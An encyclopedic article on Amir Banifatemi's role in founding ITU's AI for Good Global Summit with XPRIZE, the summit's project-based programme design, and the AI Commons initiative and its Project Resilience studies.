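# Amir Banifatemi and the AI for Good Global Summit

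## How XPRIZE and ITU founded the summit, and Banifatemi's part in it

The AI for Good Global Summit is a yearly meeting in Geneva about using artificial intelligence (AI) on problems such as hunger, disease and disasters. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs it. ITU and XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs prize competitions, organised the first summit, held from 7 to 9 June 2017. Amir Banifatemi, an engineer and investor who led XPRIZE's AI competition, chaired that summit's programme committee.

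ITU, the summit's host, dates from 1865. Its regular work is coordinating the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits and setting technical standards. In eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), ITU describes itself as having 194 member states and over 1,000 other members, mostly companies and universities.

XPRIZE is a nonprofit that sets hard goals and pays prize money to whoever achieves them. Its best-known prize offered $10 million for private space travel, and XPRIZE estimates that contestants spent over $100 million on research and development trying to win it. Prizes appeal to sponsors because contestants can together spend far more on a problem than the sponsor does.

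Both bodies took the problems they had in mind from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 for 2030. The goals cover poverty, inequality, health, education and climate, among other areas.

Banifatemi's background was in industry and venture capital. He began at the European Space Agency and then held executive posts at Airbus, at the Paris public hospital group AP-HP and in the European Commission's division for information society and media, according to ITU's *Amir Banifatemi*, a biography from his years running the AI prize. He has master's degrees in electrical engineering and biomedical sciences from Compiègne and an MBA from HEC Paris. CogX's *Amir Banifatemi*, a later conference biography, adds a doctorate in systems design. While he led the AI prize, he also managed two venture funds.

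### The AI XPRIZE

IBM and XPRIZE announced their joint IBM Watson AI XPRIZE at the TED conference in February 2016, as Vizard reported in *IBM Offers Up $5M Watson Solutions Prize* (2016). The prize, named after IBM's AI system, offered 5 million dollars to teams that could show people and AI working together on a serious problem.

Every team in this prize had to use AI, but each chose its own problem. A typical prize instead sets the goal, such as reaching space, and lets teams choose the means. Banifatemi's slides for ITU's *Roundtable on Global Initiative On AI and Data Commons*, held in January 2020, describe the prize as "technology-specific" and "challenge-agnostic". Under the timetable that XPRIZE (2016) published, teams would declare their own goal and solution, then go through milestone rounds in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and the last three would compete in a final at TED 2020.

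The drawback of that freedom was that there was no set target to decide the winner. The judges had to compare a tool against malaria with a tool for doctors treating depression, and no single measurement covers both. They scored entries on four criteria, which XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues* lists as technical impact, evidence of real-world impact, the scope for scaling that impact, and ethics and safety.

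The field shrank fast, from 10,000 registrants in 84 countries to 780 teams, then 148 competitors, then 10, according to Banifatemi's slides. Other accounts give a much smaller starting field. XPRIZE puts it at "over 150 registered teams", and Banifatemi, writing before the first summit in ITU's *Preparing for an AI-driven society*, counted 160 teams in 23 countries. The larger figures probably include everyone who signed up or formed a team before committing to compete. By the 2019 summit, 34 teams from 10 countries remained, working on 12 problem areas, according to an XPRIZE article that ITU published. Ten semi-finalists presented their work in New York in February 2020, and the judges chose three. The pandemic then delayed the end of the contest by more than a year, and it finished online in June 2021.

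The $3 million grand prize went to Zzapp Malaria, a Tel Aviv company whose software, according to XPRIZE, uses satellite and topographical data to pinpoint malaria hotspots. socalTECH's *XPRIZE Awards Winner In $5M IBM Watson AI Prize* (2021) reports that Aifred Health of Montreal, which builds decision aids for clinicians, won $1 million, and Marinus Analytics of Pittsburgh, which works on finding human trafficking, won $500,000. Zzapp continued its work after the prize, and the UN Development Programme's *Zzapp Malaria* page lists it as active in Mozambique, Kenya, and São Tomé and Príncipe. That is more than many prize winners can show, though it doesn't measure how much malaria Zzapp has prevented.

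### From a contest agreement to a summit

XPRIZE and ITU began their partnership with an agreement about the competition, signed in August 2016. XPRIZE announced it on 6 September, according to its *News + Content*. ITU would propose judges, help find datasets and test environments, and offer the teams mentors and technical experts. The announcement included no plan for a summit. The closest thing was a series of ITU talks on AI planned for events in Tunisia and Bangkok, with the Canadian investor Stephen Ibaraki moderating in Tunisia.

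ITU was one of several organizations helping XPRIZE at that point. Five days earlier, XPRIZE had announced a very similar deal with the International Federation for Information Processing, a group of computing societies, which also promised judges and mentors.

By March 2017, XPRIZE was co-hosting the summit with ITU (ITU, 2017). In the launch release, ITU's Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, offered "a neutral platform for international dialogue". Marcus Shingles, then chief executive of XPRIZE, pointed to the foundation's contests, where teams were already using AI for purposes such as teaching children in Tanzania who had no school. Banifatemi's own reason for the summit, given in his ITU post, was that debate about AI had to reach beyond specialists. He wrote that ITU and XPRIZE were joining forces "to bring the conversation to a global level".

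XPRIZE and ITU suited each other. An open-problem contest needs problems worth solving and people who have them, and the UN system has plenty of both. XPRIZE had competing teams and a corporate sponsor in the AI business. The 2017 programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), shows how they divided the work. UN agencies led or co-led most of the breakthrough groups, the working sessions meant to end in proposals. XPRIZE led the group on measuring success, and XPRIZE and ITU together led the one on a roadmap for collaboration. Zhao and Shingles both signed the foreword to the summit report that ITU (2017) published afterwards. XPRIZE also used the summit for the contest, bringing its remaining teams and their mentors together there in 2019 to plan the final year.

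### How XPRIZE's role ended

Descriptions of XPRIZE's role in the summit changed often, so no single phrase deserves much weight. At the opening in June 2017, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017) named ITU and XPRIZE as co-organisers, with 20 other UN agencies as partners. Eight months later, ITU's *2nd 'AI for Good Global Summit' takes action* (2018) named ITU as the organiser, "with support from" XPRIZE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists. By May 2018 ITU (2018) had changed "support" to "partnership", and it kept that wording in 2019. ITU's *2020 AI for Good Global Summit to scale AI-powered problem solving* then went back to "co-organized". On XPRIZE's own site, *AI & Data For The Benefit of Humanity* named the foundation as organiser, "in partnership with" ITU.

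The complete disappearance of XPRIZE's name is better evidence. NGI's 2021 notice, *AI for Good 2021*, still listed ITU as organising the summit with XPRIZE. In a UN report released that December, ITU (2021) credited 38 sister agencies "and others". ITU's *Artificial intelligence turbo-charges AI for Good*, dated 1 February 2022, listed the organisers as ITU, 40 UN organisations and Switzerland, and did not mention XPRIZE. XPRIZE's role therefore seems to have ended in 2021 or very early in 2022, though neither side appears to have announced it or given a reason. The reason may simply be that the AI XPRIZE paid its winners in June 2021, which removed the original agreement's purpose.

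The meeting had grown a great deal by then and kept growing. The first summit drew 499 participants from 93 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* slides for the 2018 edition. Of these, 43% came from industry and only 9% from governments, which is unusual for an event at a UN agency. In July 2026 ITU reported over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but comparing the two totals would overstate the summit's growth because the later one covers all of Geneva Digital Week, including the WSIS Forum, a separate and older UN meeting on digital development. The number of UN partners is a cleaner comparison, rising from 20 in 2017 to more than 50 in *About us*, ITU's current account of the programme.

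### Banifatemi's posts

In 2017 Banifatemi was both prize lead of the AI XPRIZE and "Chair of Programme Committee", according to the speaker list on ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* page. He also sat on a three-person steering committee with Ibaraki and Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau. ITU's *Steering Committee* page, which lists the three, is undated but gives Banifatemi the job title he had in 2017.

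He was much less prominent on stage, which seems fitting because his job was to choose the sessions and speakers. The printed programme for the three days doesn't list him for any session, but the captioners' transcript of ITU's *"Breakthrough" Proposals on Common Good and Sustainable Living* (2017) shows him opening the last session of the second day, in which the breakthrough groups reported back.

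In 2018 he served on both the steering and programme committees, according to ITU's slides for that year. The committees had grown to include Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and Vicki Hanson, ACM's president. In 2026 he is on an advisory panel, described in ITU's *AI for Good Brain Trust*, that helps ITU find and curate sessions. He has much less authority in this role than he had in 2017.

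By 2018 Banifatemi was leading XPRIZE's work on new frontier technologies. He later became its Chief Innovation and Growth Officer before joining Cognizant, an information technology company, as Chief Responsible AI Officer. He has remained connected with the summit since leaving XPRIZE, even after XPRIZE's own part in the event ended.

### Who founded it

At least five men have some published claim to founding the summit or the programme around it, and the claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

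Biographies of Banifatemi have generally given him more credit for founding the summit over time. The ITU biography from his XPRIZE years does not say he founded it. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Amir Banifatemi*, a 2018 speaker biography, calls him the summit's "curator", and the later CogX biography calls him "co-founder and curator". Cognizant credits him with having "initiated the AI for Good movement", and his own profile in Wellfound's *Amir Banifatemi* lists him as "Founder AI for Good". But World Economic Forum's *Amir Banifatemi*, written after he joined Cognizant, more cautiously credits him with "contributing to the establishment" of the summit.

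Ibaraki has the oldest claim to be the summit's founder. An article from the month of the first summit, IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, calls him its founder and credits him with introducing the AI XPRIZE to ITU after meeting the agency in May 2016. ITU's *Stephen Ibaraki* also gives him the title "Founder". The article's author, Dave O'Leary, was a managing partner at the investment firm that Ibaraki chaired, and he overstated the summit's reach. ITU's slides estimated a "potential cumulative" media reach of 300 million, but O'Leary described the summit as "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people. Still, Ibaraki probably did make the introduction, though that falls short of founding a summit. The claim is specific, it was published when everyone involved could have objected, and it fits with the XPRIZE announcement of September 2016, in which Ibaraki already appears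 as moderator of ITU's AI talks.

IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl* lists Scholl as a co-founder and as managing director of AI for Good from 2017 to 2023. His seat on the first steering committee supports this, and he stayed involved the longest of the three.

There is less evidence from the time for the other two claims. The Brain Trust page, which also has Banifatemi's biography, describes Frederic Werner of ITU as a "co-creator" of the summit and Neil Sahota, formerly of IBM, as having "cofounded" the AI for Good initiative. Both appear on the committee lists for 2018. For 2017, Sahota is listed as a speaker on the last afternoon, and neither man is listed on the steering committee. Werner may well have done much of the organising as an ITU official, since committee lists rarely show that kind of staff work.

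Neither ITU nor AI Commons names a person as the source of the idea for the summit. ITU traces the "spark" to its collaboration with the AI XPRIZE, and AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit* dates the idea to 2016 and credits the partnership between XPRIZE and ITU. The AI Commons omission is telling because Banifatemi co-founded that organisation, which promotes shared access to AI, and could easily have been given credit there.

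Banifatemi can fairly be called a co-founder of the summit, provided Scholl and Ibaraki are too. He led the competition that brought XPRIZE to ITU, sat on the three-man committee and chaired the programme. Only later biographies support the larger claim that he initiated a movement, and the UN was working on AI before XPRIZE got involved. Irakli Beridze, another Brain Trust member, has managed an AI programme at the UN's crime and justice research institute since 2014. The public documents from 2016 and 2017 don't establish who first suggested holding a summit.

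## How the programme was designed to turn discussion into projects

The first summit produced much discussion and a long list of ideas. The organisers wanted the second, in May 2018, to produce projects that would be carried out, so they rebuilt the programme. Banifatemi helped design both programmes, but his influence is much easier to see in the second.

### Sixteen groups in 2017

The 2017 summit ran the same cycle four times. Speakers introduced a theme, such as poverty reduction, to everyone in the main hall. Participants then split into four breakthrough groups, which met in parallel for 90 minutes. Afterwards, a rapporteur from each group returned to the hall and had about three minutes to explain two or three proposals on a slide. The audience used a phone app to answer two quick questions about each group's proposals. Shingles, the head of XPRIZE, told them this wasn't voting and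 compared it to hitting a "like" button, according to the transcript, ITU's *"Breakthrough" Proposals on Privacy, Security, Ethics and Societal Challenges* (2017).

Ninety minutes wasn't enough time to turn the privacy group's discussion into specific projects. The group proposed a world body to coordinate on privacy and security, and then model laws for countries to adopt. An audience member called both ideas "horrendously general" and said they could apply to every group that had met that day. The rapporteur, Sean McGregor, admitted that his group had little chance to disagree with the proposals because the proposals took shape only at the end of the session. By that evening, some participants were worried about the proposals' status. Scholl told the hall that they had no official standing, and the organisers changed "proposal" on the slides to "food for thought".

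One of the sixteen groups, led by XPRIZE and titled "KPI for Success", discussed how to tell whether these efforts were working. A KPI (key performance indicator) is a figure that an organisation tracks to judge its progress. The moderator, Chris Fabian of UNICEF's innovation team, asked whether people had come to Geneva "to hang out and talk or do things". In the session transcript, ITU's *Breakthrough Groups on Investment and Economic Aspects* (2017), he suggested measuring results in the world, the technology itself, and what went into it, such as the data and the mix of people on the team.

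A panellist who had built recommender systems objected to measuring the technology separately from its results. A program that recommends bread and bananas to American supermarket shoppers will nearly always be right, he said, but it is useless because they buy them anyway. In his view, an AI system works only if it achieves the intended result. McGregor added that some results are far harder to check than others. Someone can visit areas that software has labelled poor on satellite images, but when software decides where aid goes, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. An audience member imagined that a system meant to reduce the number of areas labelled poor might plant flowers on the roofs so that the areas stopped looking poor from above.

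XPRIZE staff had visible roles throughout that programme. Marie-Jose Bahnam moderated one group and co-moderated another, and Paul Bunje, the foundation's chief scientist, reported for the group on disasters. Banifatemi worked through the programme committee and ITU listed no session for him, so his ideas are hard to separate from those of Scholl, Ibaraki and the UN agencies.

### Defining the problem first

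Scholl and Banifatemi opened the 2018 summit together, and the transcript, ITU's *Goal of the Summit* (2018), is the clearest statement of their aims. Scholl wanted the summit "to be more than a conference". He asked people to bring a project that was perhaps 20, 40 or 60 percent ready and to let it mature over the three days. Ideally, he said, someone would take ownership of a project, carry it out, and return the next year to report what had worked and what hadn't.

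Banifatemi said the first step was to define the problem clearly. People could then identify a solution, and funding could follow. He called the project-based programme "a novel approach" and said it had taken almost a year to build.

At the previous summit, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, described a project that shows why it helps to start with the problem. The project sent nurses to African villages to find people with treatable eye disease. Some patients needed an operation at a hospital three to five days' walk away, and they didn't believe they would really get one. So the team gave them certificates promising an operation. The hospital would have treated them without a certificate, but patients were more willing to make the journey with one. A team that began with AI would probably have built a better eye scanner. In the same session, ITU's *Closing Session* (2017),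 Russell warned that it wasn't clear AI would be a large part of the solution to hunger.

Banifatemi later applied the idea to academic research in *AI for Good via Machine Learning Challenges* (2019). He argued that most research that could draw on real-world problems was still evaluated on industrial or toy ones. He thought competitions could steer academics toward work useful to the world as well as to science.

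Problem-first design is difficult to apply at an AI summit because the organisers have chosen the tool before anyone defines a problem. One of the four tracks in 2018 was about satellite imagery, which is a source of data, not a problem. It also requires the people who have the problem to be present. Several proposals that year were meant for African farmers and herders, yet Zhao conceded in ITU's *Closing* (2018) that the summit had few participants from the continent. ITU had promoted the event at a meeting in Africa only the week before, too late for most people to come.

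### Four tracks and 35 proposals

In 2018 four tracks replaced the sixteen groups, and each ran for a full day instead of 90 minutes. "The Summit was not about reporting, it was about building," ITU wrote in the programme. The track leads had about two months to find suitable projects, according to ITU's *Breakthrough Pitches* (2018). They advertised their tracks to the whole summit on the first evening, worked through the projects with participants on the second day, and presented the results on the third morning.

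| Track | Leads | Proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | 4 | Predicting deforestation, tracking cattle, insuring small farms |
| Health | Marcel Salathé (EPFL), Ramesh Krishnamurthy and Sameer Pujari (World Health Organization) | 15 | Detecting vision loss, spotting malnutrition in photographs, identifying snakes after a bite |
| Smart cities | Renato de Castro (smart-city consultant), Alexandre Cadain (Anima) | 7 | Combating gender violence, supporting minority languages, simulating cities |
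| Trust in AI | Huw Price and Stephen Cave (Cambridge), Francesca Rossi (IBM) | 9 | Designing an app with East African farmers, comparing countries' rules for self-driving cars |

The satellite proposals were explained in the most detail. To predict deforestation, developers would collect images of places where loggers had already cleared the trees, along with images of the same places from the year before. A program would learn the early signs, such as a new road, and alert the police or army while the forest was still standing. The insurance project would use software to estimate crop yields and flood damage from satellite images, because visiting a small farm to assess a claim costs an insurer more than the farmer can pay in premiums.

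Other proposals ranged from concepts to systems already in use. Digital Watch's *Ideas for impact* (2018) lists all the health projects. One was a digital identity system already used in some countries, and another was working open-source software that tracks health trends on social media, while a plan for public health in India was still a concept. The city leads formulated their seven projects on the morning they presented them, by combining ideas from the day before. One came close to what Banifatemi had asked for. A Brazilian city that worked with abused women brought the problem, and a partner in South Africa building a chatbot for people in abusive relationships offered a solution.

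Many of the proposals were conceived before the summit, although ITU's *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018) says the breakthrough teams "conceived" them there. Some health tools already existed, and Price said his track had developed its nine projects over two or three months, through people already close to the organisers' networks. He found this frustrating because he thought there had to be many good ideas outside those networks.

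The proposals also went through some kind of assessment. The criteria, according to IISD (2018), a sustainable development institute that reports on UN meetings, were:

- feasibility and scalability
- potential to address global challenges
- how much advocacy there was behind the project
- whether it dealt with a market failure that government and industry couldn't fix

This assessment probably filtered out few ideas. ITU had planned to have a feedback panel and mentors evaluate them and to give the results on the last day. But the transcript of the final pitches, ITU's *Ideas for Impact* (2018), contains no scores or rejections. Each track had about ten minutes, the audience sent in suggestions through an app, and ten minutes were left for discussion. The projects presented by the four tracks add up to 35, so every project the leads presented was counted, though they may have dropped weaker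 ideas earlier. The criteria also didn't cover results, the question the KPI group had struggled with a year before.

One of the organisers said in the wrap-up session, ITU's *Towards AI for Good* (2018), that they had expected about ten projects and got "three or four times more". Each extra project needed an owner and money.

Banifatemi (2018) wrote in *Can We Use AI for Global Good?*, an article for Communications of the ACM, that the XPRIZE incentive model had inspired the format. He wrote that the summit had agreed on a way to support 35 "fast-tracked" projects, which could take from six months to two or three years. The summit adopted XPRIZE's pitching but not its eliminations or prize money.

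Funding, the third of Banifatemi's steps, was the weakest part of the design. The programme gave 45 minutes to investment. In the wrap-up, a participant from London suggested inviting bankers and lenders, and one of the organisers agreed that investors could have been more prominent. ITU offered to act as a "catalyst", perhaps by matching projects with funders. Stefan Germann of the Swiss foundation Fondation Botnar hoped to launch a multimillion-dollar XPRIZE for community health care at the 2019 summit, and was looking for other foundations to share the cost.

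### What became of the proposals

An audience member at the final pitches asked how the organisers would report on the projects' progress. Kenny Chen, the moderator, said ITU "probably" had something in mind, but the only shared channel he knew of was a LinkedIn group.

The health track had the most practical plan for following up. Its fifteen proposals shared many difficulties, such as getting usable data and proving that a tool works. The track's leads proposed an ITU focus group, a standard way for the agency to start work on a new topic. Anyone can join a focus group, whether or not they belong to ITU, and ITU provides the secretariat, but the group has to find its own funding. This one would collect examples of AI in health care, work on data standards and develop ways to validate the tools. The speaker who presented the plan, probably Thomas Wiegand of the programme committee, said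 that the World Health Organization (WHO) already supported the idea. He wanted "actual deliverables" by the next summit.

ITU and WHO did set the group up. A year later, ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019) named it among the 35 projects that had come out of the 2018 summit. But ITU's original count had listed fifteen health proposals and mentioned the joint platform separately, as something participants had "also discussed". So ITU's example of a 2018 project that went ahead was a support structure for the others. It also had advantages that most of the others lacked, including a permanent secretariat and the backing of two UN agencies.

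The trust track's leads also announced a support structure, an incubator called Trust Factory that would give small competitive grants to projects like their nine and accept applications from anywhere. It had a website and some partners, and the leads used the summit to look for more. In July 2018 Banifatemi was still describing Trust Factory as "being established", and it is unclear whether it ever paid a grant. The leads also promised to report in 2019 on their work on what trust means in different cultures.

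Both Scholl and Banifatemi had tied the 2018 projects to the next summit. Banifatemi said in the wrap-up that a third summit was needed "to see at least what the projects are doing", and he repeated in his article that the 2019 summit would take stock of progress. There doesn't seem to be a public account of what happened to all 35 projects, or of any owner explaining what had failed. The focus group shows that the summit could start something lasting, but it is little evidence of how the other proposals fared. Some of them, such as the health tools already in use, might have gone ahead without any summit.

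### The 2019 programme

The third summit drew more than 2,000 participants, up from just over 800 in 2018, and lasted four days instead of three. The organisers kept the breakthrough tracks and the project pitches to an expert audience. The tracks were now health, education, human dignity and equality, space, and "scaling AI", according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit puts AI into action* (2019). Only health kept its own track under the same name. The organisers again aimed to generate new projects that people could start soon, which is in some tension with the promise to take stock of the old ones.

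The scaling track was the biggest change in approach. In 2018 the organisers asked for projects, and the track leads responded by asking for shared platforms to run them on. ITU's leaders took up that request in 2019. Zhao said that AI and data had to be "a shared resource" if anyone was serious about scaling AI for good (ITU, 2019).

There is much less evidence of what Banifatemi did in 2019. In 2018 he had spoken on a panel about data, moderated two sessions on the last day and helped lead the wrap-up. Digital Watch doesn't mention him in its summary of the 2019 summit. His ideas were prominent, though. Chaesub Lee, who directed ITU's standardisation bureau, said AI Commons embodied the community's commitment to working together.

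## AI Commons: the plan to carry pilot projects to global use

The leads of the 2018 tracks presented their projects on the morning of 17 May. That afternoon Banifatemi moderated a session on how those projects could reach people beyond a first trial. He proposed a shared framework called AI Commons. A commons is a resource that many people can use and no single user controls, such as a village pasture or freely licensed software.

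### Four groups and a way to join them

Banifatemi's diagram had four groups, according to the transcript, ITU's *Projects in Action* (2018):

- AI practitioners, such as researchers, engineers and developers
- problem owners, meaning anyone who knows a problem and wants it solved, from a mayor to a midwife
- data, in a shared "data commons"
- services, such as cloud computing and ready-made algorithms

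A collaboration framework would connect problem owners with AI practitioners. Problem owners would describe what they needed, and practitioners would use a safe test environment to check whether AI could help. If a pilot worked, the shared data and computing would help it grow into a lasting service. Banifatemi pointed out that some serious problems have too little commercial value for a company to take on. That is a good reason to have a commons, but it also means somebody other than the user usually has to pay.

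Banifatemi credited Russell, who had led the satellite track, with the idea of going beyond pilots. Russell said that turning a successful pilot into a global service was "the main stumbling block". A typical project ended with a report that went on a shelf, and a year later someone else started on the same idea.

Russell thought shared infrastructure would break this cycle because most AI applications need the same things: a supply of raw data, storage, computing, "a little bit of AI" and a way to get the results to users. If many projects shared one system, each would pay only part of its cost. More applications would make the data more valuable, which would give people a reason to collect more of it, for example by launching another satellite.

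But the needs of different projects overlap less than Russell implied. At that morning's session, ITU's *Projects in Actions* (2018), the satellite track's rapporteur explained that software can't identify crops from space until someone on the ground has recorded which crops grow where. Someone has to do that work in each region, however good the shared computing is.

### Nine years to switch on one program

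Russell's own example came from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which monitors the world for nuclear explosions. In March 2009 it invited machine-learning researchers to learn about its work. By late 2010 Russell's team essentially had a solution. The CTBTO began running the software in January 2018.

Contracts caused some of the trouble. The University of California and the UN took two years to agree on the first one, and Russell's team had solved the problem long before any money arrived. The university and the UN then took another two years to agree on the second contract, which ended up identical to the first. By the time the second round of funding came through, Russell's students had long since graduated.

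A commons with standard agreements could have removed much of this delay, and probably almost all of it for the second contract. But standard agreements only help if both sides' lawyers accept them, and Russell joked that the university and the UN each behaved like a sovereign power. Faster contracts also might not have brought the software into use sooner, because the software was ready before the funding was.

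The longest delay was the seven years between having a solution and using it. Russell said this was because some member states didn't want better monitoring of the treaty. A shared platform can't remove that objection. Russell advised getting everyone's support beforehand, and he wanted each project to have a "shepherd", someone experienced in getting such projects finished. A shepherd might have learned of the objections in 2009, but might not have been able to overcome them.

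Russell wanted to keep the time researchers spent in Vienna learning about the problem. He said AI researchers need days or weeks with problem owners and can't just take the data away and send back results.

Russell didn't mention any delay caused by a shortage of data, storage or computing. His example therefore strongly supports standard contracts and shepherds, but offers little support for the shared infrastructure that he and Banifatemi were proposing. The satellite track's experience was better evidence for infrastructure, because its members had working pilots but lacked the engineers and money to expand them.

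### The technical design

Trent McConaghy presented a design for the commons that he had worked on with Banifatemi, Russell and others. Digital Watch's *Projects in action* (2018) identifies him as the founder of Ocean Protocol, a data-sharing project, and BigchainDB, a database company. Both used blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records without a central owner, and his design relied on it too.

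The design centred on a network that no single organisation would own or control. It would hold datasets, AI models and descriptions of problems. Problem owners would post problems on one set of websites, and practitioners would use another to work on them in "sandboxes", or protected test areas. Cloud companies and anyone with a spare hard drive could supply storage and computing.

The network would carry both free and priced data, because McConaghy thought that offering only free data would drive the owners of priced data into separate systems. The mix also partly answered an audience member's question from that morning about who would pay for collecting, cleaning and storing data. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI had suggested platforms that pay people for their data, while one of the rapporteurs had admitted that it was a hard problem. But many of Banifatemi's problem owners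 couldn't afford to buy data, so pricing it would not help in their case.

Each contributor would add a digital signature, a code that shows who supplied a file. The network would record every later step, from the raw data to the cleaned version to the finished model, so users could decide whether to trust it. Because signatures can't show that data is accurate, McConaghy also wanted to reward people who cleaned it, so that the best datasets would stand out.

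To protect privacy, owners could keep encrypted data behind their own firewall and choose who could use it. McConaghy also wanted to use multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The system would include standard legal documents for licensing, the part most relevant to Russell's contract trouble.

McConaghy said repeatedly that people were already building all this. He was one of them, so he had a commercial interest in the choice of technology. The delays Russell had described were mostly legal and political, and McConaghy said selling chip-design software to large companies could take up to four years, even when the software was good.

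Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who had co-led the trust track, wanted to bring in social scientists, who could explain how a system might change a community, and the people whose data the system uses. Policymakers and researchers would also take part. She wanted the commons to include tools for detecting bias, checking a system's values and explaining its decisions. She also objected to treating data as the whole of AI, since many tasks also need planning or logical reasoning. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, warned in the same session that good projects could mask harmful uses of AI.

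### From endorsement to a work programme

The idea got formal support a year later, when participants at the 2019 summit agreed that global impact would require "common enabling infrastructure", according to an ITU press release. The release listed 23 supporters of AI Commons, including XPRIZE, Ocean Protocol and the Montreal AI institute Mila. Microsoft sponsored the summit, but the list included no large cloud provider, city or national ministry. Two of Banifatemi's four groups, computing services and problem owners, were therefore thinly represented.

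Banifatemi compared the project to Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world maintain together. He described AI Commons in The Living Library's *Introducing 'AI Commons'* as a "knowledge space" for learning how to solve problems with AI. The comparison works well for knowledge and code, which anyone can copy without leaving less for others, but it fits poorly with computing, which someone has to pay for by the hour, and with medical or personal data, which people can't freely copy. A knowledge space is a more modest goal than the global services Russell wanted.

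By then AI Commons was an organisation as well as an idea. Banifatemi's January 2020 slides for ITU list a founding team that includes Russell, Rossi and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They also list a 2019 roundtable in Dubai and workshops in Montreal and Paris.

Those slides were for a two-day roundtable in Geneva, which began the Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons. About 100 people attended. Banifatemi explained the background, made the case for collaboration and moderated the session on projects. The programme from ITU suggested working groups on repositories, marketplaces, infrastructure and benchmarks. Three months later, ITU's *Join the Global Initiative on 'AI and Data Commons'* announced three workstreams instead:

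- Repositories would collect knowledge and lists of experts, projects and standards, and match problems with people working on them.
- Marketplaces would connect users to datasets and AI models, and study what would persuade owners to share.
- Projects Scaling would help existing projects grow.

Infrastructure, the centre of Russell's argument, no longer had its own workstream. It remained under Projects Scaling as Project Zero, a planned global service for analysing satellite images. Project One would support Technovation, an existing organisation that teaches young women and families to use AI on local problems. Project Two would help XPRIZE's new Pandemic Alliance collect data on pandemics such as COVID-19. Only Project Zero would have tested whether shared infrastructure could turn pilots into global services, and no public record of a working version seems to exist.

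The Global Data Pledge has produced even fewer visible results. ITU launched it in a 45-minute webinar on 16 July 2020, according to the programme's page, *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons*. The page doesn't list any organisation that pledged data or any resulting dataset.

### Project Resilience

The Initiative's main product is Project Resilience, which ITU launched on 26 October 2021 as an open platform for decisions on subjects such as health and the environment. It grew out of another XPRIZE contest, the Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020 and 2021.

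Teams in that contest wrote predictors, which forecast COVID-19 cases in a region under measures such as school closures, and prescriptors, which recommended a schedule of measures. Countries couldn't try out every team's recommendations, so the organisers used a predictor to estimate how well each schedule would work. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 teams from 23 countries took part.

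After the contest, Meyerson and colleagues tried to combine the teams' ideas. They trained a separate neural network to imitate each of the 169 submitted prescriptors. Over 100 generations, an evolutionary program then mixed pairs of networks, made random changes and kept the best results. The evolved networks improved on about 75% of the imitated originals' best trade-offs between fewer cases and looser restrictions. Some teams with unimpressive entries contributed a surprisingly large share of the final solutions, which is good evidence for Banifatemi's view that problem-solving should be open to many people.

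The 75% figure comes entirely from simulation. Meyerson and colleagues used the same predictor to evolve the networks and to score them, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the predictor's mistakes. They also gave every type of measure the same weight, so closing schools counted the same as a public information campaign of equal strictness. They had not yet tested the system with real decision-makers.

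The first study built on the platform itself, *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, was about land use. Converting farmland to forest absorbs carbon, but changing land is costly and people need food, so Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) looked for policies that would cut the most carbon while changing the least land. They trained a predictor on nearly 39 million records covering 1851 to 2011 and tested it on the following decade. They then evolved prescriptors that could not alter cities or undisturbed natural land such as old rainforest.

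Two simple rules served as comparisons. One took land evenly from all types and turned it into forest. The other started with the land type that would save the most carbon. The measure was hypervolume, the share of possible outcomes that a method's policies match or beat.

| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Evolved policies | 0.616 |
| Converting the most valuable land first | 0.566 |
| Converting all types evenly | 0.512 |

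With about 20% of the land changed, a typical evolved policy was predicted to save 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 12 and 14 for the two simple rules. The rules did slightly better when little land changed.

The evolved policy beat the better rule on average by making a few large changes in the places where they would save the most carbon. It did better on both carbon and land change in only one of 24,204 test cases. This strategy works well for someone who can choose among places worldwide. It is much less useful to a local official, who controls one area and may learn only that it should give up most of its farmland. When Young and colleagues also limited cropland loss in a further run, some policies still beat the better rule on all three measures.

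They call the system a "proof-of-concept". Its map squares are a quarter of a degree wide, about 28 kilometres at the equator, and it treats all crops as one type. According to ITU, the study won a "Best Pathway to Impact" award at a climate workshop of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Banifatemi is in the acknowledgements but isn't an author.

At the 2025 summit, Cognizant's AI lab showed a newer tool that gives advice on irrigation. It uses AquaCrop, a crop growth simulator, to suggest how dry the soil should get before a farmer waters it and how much of the field to cover with mulch. The aim is to get a good yield with less water and lower costs. In Cognizant's *Building trustworthy AI together* (2025), Banifatemi wrote that the tool offers farmers and policymakers "practical, data-informed support", and that such tools "aren't just technical demonstrations".

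Project Resilience's *Irrigation Strategy Optimization* page describes the tool more cautiously. It lists "contact with agricultural decision makers" as something the project still needs, and includes the question of whether the tool's soil-moisture thresholds are useful in practice. The developers had built the tool before finding out whether farmers could use it, whereas Banifatemi's 2018 plan began with the problem owner.

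### What became of the 2018 design

Some parts of the commons exist, but most of the ambitious ones don't, or at least have left no public record.

| Proposed in 2018 | Publicly visible result |
|---|---|
| A place to post problems | Built, as a website sorted by SDG |
| Shared data, models and code | Partly built, project by project |
| A network without a single controller | No sign of one |
| Free and priced data side by side | A workstream in 2020, but no known marketplace |
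| Signed records of where data came from | None found |
| Standard contracts | None found, though a data licence is in development |
| Shared tools for detecting bias | None found |
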